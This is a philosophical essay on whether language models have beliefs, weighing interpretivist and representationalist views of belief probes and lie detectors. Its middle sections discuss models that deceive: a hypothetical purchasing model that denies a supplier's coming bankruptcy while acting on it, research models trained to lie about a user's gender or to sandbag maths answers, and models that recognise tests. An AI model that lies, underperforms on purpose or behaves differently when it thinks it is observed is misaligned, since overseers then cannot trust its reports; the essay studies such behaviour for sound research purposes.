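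Whether the two systems have the same total behavior depends on whether total behavior includes what a system would do after someone altered its activations. Interpretivists have reason to leave this out, since we don't usually judge what people believe now by what they would do after brain surgery. They seem to have the better argument here, because the network only predicts moves. As with Dennett's thermostat, so little connects its states to anything in particular that it may be generous to credit it with either belief. If it could also say which color was winning, or recognize its own discs after a break, the two beliefs might lead to different behavior.

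### The case for representationalism, and what it costs

The representationalist's argument from these cases is:

1. Two systems could have the same total behavior even though different inner processes produced it.
2. In at least one such pair, one system has a belief that the other lacks.
3. So total behavior doesn't fix belief, and inner processes make a difference.

The Othello networks give little support to step 2, since it is odd to say that they differ in belief merely because they store the board differently. The contrast between Aunt Bertha and the lookup machine supports step 2 much better.

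Someone who accepts the argument has to explain which inner differences matter. Block's example shows at most that one kind of processing isn't enough for thought, and his Martians show that very different kinds can be enough. If every difference in storage made a difference in belief, the two Othello networks would have different beliefs about every position while choosing the same moves in all of them. A theory that appeals to human processing also depends on what that processing turns out to be. Block says he isn't sure how he would respond if people turned out to work like his machine. On one theory of what "intelligence" refers to, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent.

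The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that a probe could find a particular belief. Lewis accepts that beliefs are inner states but thinks they may be like a map, with no separate part for each proposition.

Interpretivists who reject the argument also face a problem. If they say that total behavior alone determines belief, they have to credit the lookup machine with everything Aunt Bertha believes. They can avoid this by adding a condition about inner processing, but then they have to explain why inner processing matters to whether a system has beliefs but not to which ones it has. They could point to how people already interpret one another. If we learned that a friend was replaying stored responses, we might take back every belief we had attributed to them. If we learned instead that the friend's brain stored geography in an unusual way, we would still think they believed Paris was in France.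 A representationalist can accept that these are our present habits and still expect the science of the mind to change them, as thermometers changed people's judgments about heat.

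## Can a model have a belief that it hides?

Many researchers who build belief probes hope to catch a model that says one thing and believes another. Such a probe could be useful even to an interpretivist, who ties belief to behavior, because a liar's words are only part of what the liar does and would do.

### Denying a fact and planning around it

Suppose a language model handles purchasing for a factory and has access to the company's e-mail. A confidential message says that Hartwell, which makes the factory's valves, will be bankrupt within weeks. When the production manager asks whether Hartwell is in trouble, the model answers that it has no reason to think so. The same week, it cuts a new contract with Hartwell from two years to two months, insists on delivery before payment, orders twice the usual number of valves and asks two competitors for quotes.

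An interpreter who takes the answer at face value needs a separate explanation for each of the four purchasing decisions. If the model instead believes that Hartwell is about to fail and wants to keep a confidential message confidential, that explains all four decisions and the answer. Davidson's interpreter would prefer this explanation because it makes more sense of the model's conduct as a whole. Dennett would prefer it because it predicts more, for example that the model will advise against lending Hartwell any equipment. Lewis's principles also allow for the denial, since they don't imply that people will voice a belief they have reason to keep secret.

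The interpreter still has to rule out a reflex, since training may have taught the model to shorten contracts whenever the word "bankrupt" appears near a supplier's name. To test this, the interpreter resets the model to its state before it read the message, changes the message to say that one of the competitors is going bankrupt, and runs the week again. If the model now signs with Hartwell for two years and doesn't ask that competitor for a quote, it is responding to more than the word "bankrupt". The interpreter could also try a task outside purchasing, such as advising an employee who has a job offer from Hartwell.

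Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, who adopt Dennett's account of belief, recommend tests of this kind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In one of their examples, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner looks openly sceptical and the dog carries on as before, the dog probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

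They also explain why it is harder to identify the beliefs of a model that only talks than those of a dog. We are fairly sure what animals want, so we can work out their beliefs from their actions, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything. If a chatbot makes a claim and later contradicts it, we may have no reason to treat one statement rather than the other as its real belief. The purchasing model is an easier case because it spends money on the assumption that Hartwell will fail.

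### A belief that would never show

Suppose instead that the hidden belief makes no difference to anything the model does or would do. It signs the two-year contract and pays in advance. It would tell the employee that the job was safe. It would not reveal the belief in its private notes, with a fortune at stake, or after the bankruptcy had become public and secrecy no longer mattered. In every situation, it would act exactly like a model that believes Hartwell is sound.

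Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about a speaker's beliefs, and this interpreter would conclude that the model thinks Hartwell is sound. Dennett would agree, because attributing the hidden belief wouldn't improve any prediction. If a probe gave a high score to "Hartwell is about to go bankrupt", both would say that it had detected something about the model's workings, but not a belief. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy makes a similar point about zombies, imaginary creatures that act exactly as we do but have no conscious experience: "A total pretence would not be a pretence at all".

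Representationalists can appeal to Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior*, which imagines "super-spartans" who take such pride in bearing pain that they never show it. The super-spartans still seem to be in pain, which is a problem for anyone who defines pain by behavior. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviorists by pointing out that most of them never said everyone in pain must groan. They usually claimed only that a change in someone's state of mind also changes what they are inclined to do, in ways that others could find out. That defense covers the model that secretly stocks up on valves, but not the model whose behavior would never differ at all.

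The example may also work better for pain than for belief. Even if a super-spartan's pain would never affect what they do, it still seems to hurt. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett argued that belief has no such feeling. Coming to believe something may bring relief or smugness, but simply believing it doesn't feel like anything. So if the model's belief about Hartwell would never affect its behavior, a representationalist can't identify the belief by how it feels and has to point to what the state does inside the model.

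The state might have many effects inside the model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on functionalism notes that functionalists typically draw finer distinctions between inner states than behavior reveals. Suppose the state leads the model to infer internally that valves will run short in March and that the factory needs another supplier, but a later stage replaces these conclusions with the ones the model would reach if Hartwell were sound. A representationalist can say that the model believes Hartwell is failing and that something stops the belief from reaching its output.

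Now suppose the developers remove the later stage by further training that never mentions Hartwell, and the model immediately starts buying valves elsewhere. It is natural to say that the model believed this all along. An interpretivist can reply that total behavior covers what a system would do as it is, not after someone has altered it, so the model was only ready to form the belief until the training made it do so. The representationalist's view that the model already had the belief seems better here, because the training taught it nothing about Hartwell.

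Smith and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They don't require an explicit inner representation for belief, but suggest that one might be sufficient. If it is sufficient regardless of how the system would behave, then total behavior doesn't determine belief, and the model with the blocked conclusions has a hidden belief after all.

The disagreement matters less for safety than it may seem. If a model is waiting for a chance to act against its developers, its belief would show in its behavior if the chance came, so an interpretivist can credit it with the belief now, even if the chance never comes. A belief that would make no difference to the model's behavior in any circumstance can't lead it to do harm, at least until someone changes the model.

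### Thirteen models trained to lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need cases where they already know that a model is lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to produce such cases at the UK's AI Security Institute. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. If a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may instead have changed its belief, or given it a reflex that involves no belief about the sky.

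Cooney and colleagues produced their first set of lies by giving 31 models trivia questions with prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, such as through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took this as evidence that it knew the answer. But a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. When they gave models less plausible characters to play, the models nearly always dropped the part once told to stop. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their prompted lies may be sincere, and use them mainly to compare detectors.

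For stronger evidence, they trained 13 models to lie, starting from two versions of Qwen. They wrote a description of each hidden behavior, had the original model answer about 2,000 questions with that description in its prompt, and used another model to tidy up the answers. They then trained Qwen on the questions and answers, leaving out the description. One model invented academic citations about AI safety, and another made deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Four models were trained to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it.

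One of these four shows the same pattern as the purchasing model. A user asked it to translate into French a passage about being pleased with a trip to the bakery. The model used "allée" and "contente", the forms a woman would use for herself. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this. It then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

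Cooney and colleagues checked the models' beliefs mainly by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They discarded any lie whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But they had trained the models on text that included such reasoning, so a model might have learned to write "I know the user is female" as mechanically as it learned to deny it. They therefore gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks in which the belief was relevant but the question didn't mention it. The gender models based on the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60 percent of these tasks, and those based on the newer one in 78 percent. A model could often give a good answer without using the belief, so these rates didn't need to reach 100 percent. On 94 percent of the new problems, including a puzzle disguised as a hedge fund interview question, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

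The new tasks covered six of the 13 models. For the other seven, the only evidence of belief was their written reasoning. Both kinds of evidence are behavior, since written reasoning is text that a model produces. An interpreter would want more evidence from behavior, such as whether a model that takes every user to be a woman revises that assumption when a user mentions being a father.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and most did badly by this standard. For three families, the developers had confirmed only that the model behaved as intended, for example by giving weak answers unless the prompt contained a password. The developers of another family said their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. In another, the model gave hints about a secret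 word that had never appeared in its training text. This is better evidence, but the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word. The strongest earlier case was also a model with a secret about the user's gender, but the version trained to assume the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time.

### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. The first was a separate language model that read the whole conversation, including the tested model's reasoning, and graded how likely it was that the tested model had lied. The second asked the tested model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and looked for a telltale pattern in the probabilities of its answers. The other two were probes on activations. The researchers trained the Apollo probe, a design from earlier work, on the model's activations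 for true and false statements from an existing collection, which they paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They trained their own "Did-You-Lie" probe on the activations at the moment when a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied.

The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the median score was 0.85 for the Apollo probe and 0.81 for the Did-You-Lie probe. On the trained models, these scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, and the score of the detector that asked unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave it an advantage.

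The Apollo probe could partly distinguish lies from honest answers despite its score of 0.52. Cooney and colleagues set its threshold to flag about 1 percent of ordinary answers. A detector that clears 99 percent of honest answers and catches only 5 percent of lies scores 0.52. Without a fixed threshold, the probe ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75 percent of the time. That ranking could help in choosing which conversations to examine, but it is far too weak to justify accusing a model of lying.

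The researchers also prompted an untrained Qwen with the description of the gender secret. Even then, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.5, though it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 68 percent of the time. The Apollo probe therefore seems to carry over poorly to this kind of lie, whether a prompt or training produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the training weakened that probe.

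A representationalist might wonder whether the probes were wrong. If training had only taught a model to write certain sentences, the model wouldn't have the belief, and a probe that found no lie would be right. The French translations make this unlikely for the gender models, but it is harder to rule out for the seven models where the only evidence is their written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues admit that some of their labels may be mistaken, so even a perfect detector might not get a perfect score.

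They also point out that testing a lie detector is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. Smith and colleagues noted in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still relied on written reasoning, and warned that later models might deceive without it. A detector could do well on lies that show in written reasoning and still miss those that don't.

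### When a probe and an answer disagree

If a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model may simply be unsure. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far weaker than today's models. They asked each model questions and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They also trained a probe on its activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer a 90 percent chance of being wrong.

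Other researchers had described conflicts between a model's answers and a probe as lies. Liu and colleagues used the label "deception" only where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and even then they made no claim about intent. In most conflicts, the model or the probe was uncertain. On science exam questions, GPT-J was right 84.1 percent of the time and the probe 88.6 percent. Confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Combining the two raised accuracy to 90.5 percent, so each had information the other lacked.

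The probes did better partly because their confidence matched how often they were right. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with 90 percent confidence, while a probe gives "no" a probability of 55 percent each time. If the probe's probabilities are accurate, it gets 55 questions right and the model gets 45, but this doesn't show that the model secretly knew any of the answers. An interpreter should say that the model had no settled belief and sounded too sure.

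One of the three sets of questions produced a significant number of "deception" cases. GPT-J's direct answers to it were right 50.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, while the probe was right 71 percent of the time. This gap may not be evidence of hidden knowledge, because Liu and colleagues used only one wording for each set and thought that a better one would probably change the results. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe's by 4 percentage points on this set and by 6.9 on the science questions, but 1.7 points less accurate on the third set.

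In 2026, Cooney and colleagues used prompted lies only where the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, which removes many of the uncertain cases that Liu and colleagues found. Under this restriction, detectors did better on more capable models, so uncertainty doesn't explain every conflict.

Direct questions can also produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything, 22 yes-or-no questions about secret goals and similar matters. It wrongly confessed four times, once to having a hidden objective. They also asked about four specific hidden behaviors it didn't have, and it confessed to each in 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while the two Qwen models did so at most once. If a probe's result contradicted one of these confessions, an interpretivist should trust the probe, because nothing else in the model's behavior fits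 the confession.

### Before any behavior shows it

Defenders of probes can say that waiting for behavior may mean waiting too long. If the purchasing model reads the message about Hartwell tonight and changes its orders tomorrow, a probe might detect the belief tonight. Interpretivists can accept this, because what the model would do is already settled tonight, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The model can therefore already have the belief, and the probe can be right.

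To show later that the probe was right, researchers should write down in advance what the model will do if it has the belief and what it will do if it doesn't. The behavior must also fit the particular belief. If a probe indicates that the model expects Hartwell to fail, a shortened contract would support that reading, but a forged invoice wouldn't, even though forgery is worse. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they help to spot some kind of misbehavior, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about what a model believes. They think current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope. The forged invoice would support only the weak hope.

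The strong hope is attractive because one harmful action may be a mistake that won't happen again, whereas evidence that a model has a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harm. An interpretivist would value the reading for the same reason.

If the right occasion never comes up, researchers can stage it, but the model may recognize the test. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked it to guess the author's job. It often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. A model that acts on a hidden belief only when it thinks nobody is testing it would pass any test it recognized. A probe would be most useful in this situation, but its readings would also be hardest to confirm.

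Later events could still confirm a probe's readings. If the model eventually acts on the belief in real use, researchers can run the probe on its saved conversations from the weeks before and check whether the score was already high. They should do the same for similar models that never acted that way, because a probe that always gives high scores would also pass the first test. Researchers could also train the model to stop concealing things and then question it. Cooney and colleagues list this as one way to verify a belief, but warn that the training must not teach the belief it is supposed to reveal. A representationalist could treat a confession after such training as good evidence of what the model believed before. An interpretivist would first ask whether the training had changed what the model would do in other respects.

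Researchers might also infer that the model has the belief from the fact that it read the message about Hartwell, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Smith and colleagues cite work in which training models on invented documents sometimes failed to give them the intended false beliefs, especially when those beliefs were implausible.

If no evidence of this kind ever turned up, Davidson and Dennett would eventually stop attributing the hidden belief to the model. A representationalist could keep attributing it, but only by trusting a probe that had worked on other hidden beliefs, which researchers would know about because they had been revealed.

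## Whose behavior is interpreted when the subject is a language model?

The purchasing model was easy to interpret because it did only one job. The network behind it could have been writing a wedding speech for one person and playing a pirate for another during the same week. A person's behavior comes from one body with one history, so an interpreter of people knows which actions belong together. An interpreter of a language model first has to decide which outputs to count as the behavior of a single subject.

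Suppose a user asks a model to play a ship's surgeon in 1740. The surgeon says that damp sea air causes scurvy and orders dry hammocks for the crew. In another conversation, the same model tells a nutrition student that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. If we take every line as sincere and interpret the two conversations together, we get a subject that contradicts itself, but interpreting them separately gives us two subjects that each make sense.

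### Network, character or conversation

One candidate for the subject of interpretation is the network. Its total behavior is every reply it would give to every prompt, including its replies when asked to play a liar or a flat-earther. We can't interpret this behavior by counting replies. If a tenth of all conversations about scurvy were role-plays of a surgeon in 1740, it wouldn't follow that the network was only 90 percent confident that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. A better interpretation is that the network knows the cause and can work out what such a surgeon would have said. This would explain why the surgeon never mentions vitamins, and why the network gives the modern answer again as soon as the user ends the role-play.

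Another candidate is the character the model plays. The surgeon believes in damp air, and we can use that belief to predict what the surgeon will say next. The helpful assistant that a company trains its model to play is also a character, and it appears in millions of conversations. Shanahan suggests that a model plays a distribution of characters at once. The text of a conversation gradually narrows that distribution.

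The subject could also be a single conversation. Many conversations begin with no memory of earlier ones, so what a user tells a model about their allergies today may make no difference to its advice tomorrow. But one conversation can include several characters, as when a user stops a role-play and asks the model what the surgeon it was playing got wrong.

An interpreter can't tell from the chat window alone whose behavior they are interpreting. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that one name and one column of text can hide retrieved memories, safety filters and calls to several models.

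Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues for a version of the view that the subject is the conversation. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) goes through the alternatives that Chalmers rejects. The weights are only numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them. The subject is not a particular machine either, because each machine serves many conversations, and a company can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing. The subject could be a running copy of the model that different machines keep going in turn. But a company can switch to a different model partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

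Chalmers therefore chooses what he calls a thread, a series of stretches of processing, each of which receives the record of the conversation from the one before. If a machine in Texas answers your first message and one in Virginia answers your second, the two stretches of processing belong to the same thread because the second machine received the record of the first exchange. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a thread to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart between them, but it is a real thing that you can put a book in and come back to.

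The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that passing on a transcript is enough to make successive respondents the same one. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. If one of them promised that the patient would have the same doctor from now on, because each would pass a full transcript to the next, the patient would not be convinced. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that two doctors differ in many ways that a transcript doesn't capture, whereas two running copies of one model are functionally identical, so the second copy will treat the transcript exactly as the first would have. They concede that this reply doesn't help if the company sends some messages to a larger model and some to a smaller one.

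Keeling and Street's main reply is that the user and the model create the character together, so it was never inside the network. They compare this to two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, one as a queen and the other as a bard, who create both characters together by each keeping track of what the queen and the bard would think. We can't predict such a conversation in practice without attributing beliefs to the character, so they count the character as a real pattern in Dennett's sense, like a glider in the Game of Life. On this view, the character's mind depends partly on the user's brain, and a probe could read only the network's share of it. This is fairly plausible for a long role-play, but less so for an agent that repairs software while its user is asleep.

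Dennett's standard of prediction suggests that an interpretivist can attribute beliefs to both a character and the network that writes it, with each attribution true only of its own subject. When a language model writes a story about a surgeon, the surgeon's beliefs predict the next line of the story, and the network's beliefs predict how it will answer a user who asks for real medical advice.

### What the probe reads

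A probe reads the network's activations whether we want to interpret the network or the character it is playing. Suppose researchers interrupt the role-play and run the sentence "A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy" through the network. If the network still knows the cause, a high score would be accurate for the network but not for the surgeon, and a low score would be the reverse.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers identified a direction in a model's activations that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, then replayed pre-written conversations through the model. In one, the model starts describing the spiritual power of chakras, energy centers in the body according to some Indian traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. Scores along the direction hardly changed for answers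 to generic questions, but they inverted for questions connected with the conversation, so that factual answers looked non-factual and vice versa.

If the subject is the character, this is an excellent result for the probe, since someone who believes in chakras still knows plenty of ordinary facts. If the subject is the network, either it changed its mind during the conversation or the direction doesn't track its beliefs. An interpreter could test which is true by ending the role-play and asking for serious advice. If the model immediately gave the factual answer, the best interpretation would be that the network had never changed its mind and the probe had followed the character. The conversations were also scripted, so an interpreter would want to see how the model continued them in its own words.

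Taking the conversation as the subject affects how researchers should use a probe. In the mountain pass example, running the test sentence in a fresh conversation kept a mention of snow chains from affecting the score. But on Chalmers's view, a fresh conversation is a different subject and may not have the belief. Researchers could instead copy the original conversation, add the test sentence to the copy, record the activations and delete the copy. They would then have to measure the probe's error rates in similar conversations, including ones that mention snow chains. If the conversation passed from one network to another, they would also need a probe for each network, because the same direction can mean different things in different networks.

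### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for evidence of belief in how models use names. They start from the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs of its own. On this view, a model's words refer to things only derivatively, just as a photocopy of the name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original page was referring to him.

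New sentences aren't a problem for the library view. A program that replaces names in sentences with other names could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Even if nobody has ever written this sentence, it is meaningful, though false, because its words and grammar come from human writing.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is clearly Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed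 characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names, so even the things it names are new. Lederman and Mahowald didn't test how reliably models can do this, and their argument assumes that they can.

Defenders of the library view could look for some other human intention that gives the name its reference. It could come from the people who rate a model's answers during training, but models seem to produce meaningful text without that stage. The developers may have intended the model's words to refer, much as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures, even ones that nobody has thought about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this kind of explanation. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one to chat and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's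 words meant anything. The user may have intended the name to refer to somebody, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think an appeal to the reader is most promising, but it must explain why words that the wind happens to write in sand mean nothing, although people can read them.

It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. For an interpretivist, the model really has this intention if attributing it explains the model's behavior well. Roughly, Lederman and Mahowald hold that a hypothesis explains behavior well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as appealing to gravity, but it wrongly predicts that the apple would also roll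 off a table. Explaining why someone buys coffee by describing their cells is vastly more complicated than saying that they want coffee, and not accurate enough to make up for it. The hypothesis about Robespierre is simple and predicts how the model would answer many further questions about Marion Starlight.

The argument can work even if we are unsure of interpretivism. Suppose you give interpretivism a 30 percent chance of being true. You think the new names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 50 to 80 percent if interpretivism is true, and leave it at 10 percent if it is false. Your overall probability then rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 percent to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 percent. Someone who gives interpretivism only a 2 percent chance would go from 10.8 to 11.4 percent, so the evidence has little effect on a confident opponent's view.

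In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs can have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that the outputs are meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald, by contrast, think that the appearance of meaning is at least some evidence of meaning. I find it hard to believe that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody when we can use the text to work out who it is, though a reader could also make out a message in marks left by the wind.

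A researcher could test for the supposed intention by saving the conversation after a first sentence saying only that Marion Starlight was born in the 18th century, then having the model continue it a hundred times. If every continuation described Robespierre, the model had already settled on him. If some described Mozart, it had not yet settled on anyone, which would fit Shanahan's picture of a narrowing range. In either case, the intention belongs to that conversation, because the same network won't connect the name with Robespierre when somebody else mentions it. Lederman and Mahowald regard new names as one of many pieces of evidence needed to decide whether models have beliefs.

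### Is there enough behavior to interpret?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that it is easier to make the case that language models have beliefs on a representationalist view than on an interpretivist one. Representationalists can study a model's inner states directly, and will learn more as the techniques improve. Interpretivists need to find actions that promote goals, because they attribute beliefs and desires together. In Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. On this view, a system whose behavior was too disorganized might have no beliefs, even if it represented a great deal about the world.

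Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the worry that a model that only writes text hardly acts at all. Some models control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up. And a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. Text is also enough to play games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Researchers found that GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the receiver, whereas GPT-4 asked for less as the receiver if it had previously made the offers.

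Better evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as code editors and web browsers. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose a program crashes every 29 February. An agent guesses that the date-handling routine is at fault, writes a test with that date, rewrites the routine and runs the test. The test still fails, so the agent restores the routine and looks for the fault in the calendar display. An interpreter can watch it form a belief, act on it and give it up. Herrmann and Levinstein worried that a model couldn't collect its winnings from a bet, but this agent finds out whether its guess was right.

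Goldstein and Levinstein mention three reasons for caution. The first is that a user sets the agent's goals. This doesn't seem very important, since a house painter's wish to paint your door blue also comes from you, and it still explains what the painter does. The user also never mentioned the date routine, so the agent's belief about it doesn't come from the instructions. The second is that agents may start each session with no memory of the last, so they don't build up lasting beliefs. That makes them short-lived subjects, but a person who forgot everything each night would still have beliefs during the day. The third and most serious is the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, not the ability to weigh one norm against another. An agent's apparent goals might then be a patchwork from its training, its developer's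 instructions and the user's request.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is still open. But AI agents have largely removed one reason for doubt, which was that models offer too little behavior to interpret. An agent that works on a program for a day makes hundreds of choices, and many of them make sense only if we attribute particular beliefs to it. Most of these beliefs are about code, so we may need other tasks to learn what the model believes about history or its own developers. And a large amount of behavior is useful to an interpreter only if it all belongs to one subject.

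### Answers that change with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Shanahan and others have noted that a model can behave very differently after a slight change to a question. If a model answers that raw kidney beans are poisonous when you ask "Are raw kidney beans dangerous?" but harmless when you ask "Can I put raw kidney beans in a salad?", it is hard to say what it believes about them.

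One of their replies is that each session with a model produces a new agent. A session that writes poetry has no interest in chess, and one that plays chess wants to win, but each makes sense by itself. This fits Chalmers's threads and handles differences between tasks well, but it handles the kidney beans less well. We could say that there are two agents with opposite beliefs, but if we did this for every contradiction, no system could ever count as incoherent. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that we don't need to do this, at least for highly capable models, because a single degree of belief predicted most of the models' answers.

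Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the unstable answers. The model would then know that the beans are poisonous and tell some people what they hoped to hear. An interpreter could check this by giving the model a task in which nobody has expressed a wish, such as writing cooking instructions for a canteen. If it always includes boiling the beans, whatever it has told the people who asked, the interpretation that it knows and sometimes flatters is a good one. If its instructions vary as much as its answers do, it has no settled belief about the beans, even if its probe score is steady.

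### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers avoids deciding whether any of this amounts to belief. He says that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behavior is interpretable as that of a system that believes *p*. Interpretivists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers offers this only as the definition of a new term, so someone who rejects interpretivism can still use it. The term also clarifies the dispute over probes, because interpretivists and representationalists can agree that a reading of a model's quasi-beliefs must, by definition, be judged by the model's behavior. They disagree only about whether a probe could find anything more that counts as belief.

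Chalmers admits, in a passage that Congdon quotes, that quasi-beliefs are "cheap": a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs can reverse as soon as a user asks it to play a villain, which makes the term less useful. Chalmers answers worries about instability by saying that a core of consistent behavior is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none in some areas. In the villain case, the network may also keep its quasi-beliefs while the character has different ones.

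In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretivism ascribes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to clean the apartment, but DeVita says this explanation doesn't track reality. Likewise, the chess computer Deep Blue may only have been processing data about positions, not pondering its moves. Words such as "believe" and "know" come from the study of creatures with brains, and DeVita fears that applying them to machines will lead people to assume the machines have the same inner states. DeVita thinks quasi-beliefs don't help, because the explanations they provide are hollow and could miss rich states peculiar to AI systems.

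An interpretivist will reply that processing data about positions may be how a computer ponders a move, just as firing neurons is how we do. DeVita's examples show that the vacuum cleaner lacks our kind of inner states, but interpretivists deny that belief requires such states. They can agree that the vacuum cleaner, like Dennett's thermostat, is a poor candidate for having beliefs. A language model that repairs programs and gives up its mistaken guesses is a much better candidate.

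The warning about hollow explanations has more force, because two systems with the same quasi-beliefs could work very differently inside. DeVita would describe AI systems in neutral terms, such as "B-state" for the counterpart of belief. A B-state links a question, a base of information and an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. Researchers would still have to find out how certain the system was. They could ask it, observe how much it risked on the answer or train a probe, but if the results disagreed, they would have to decide which one to correct.
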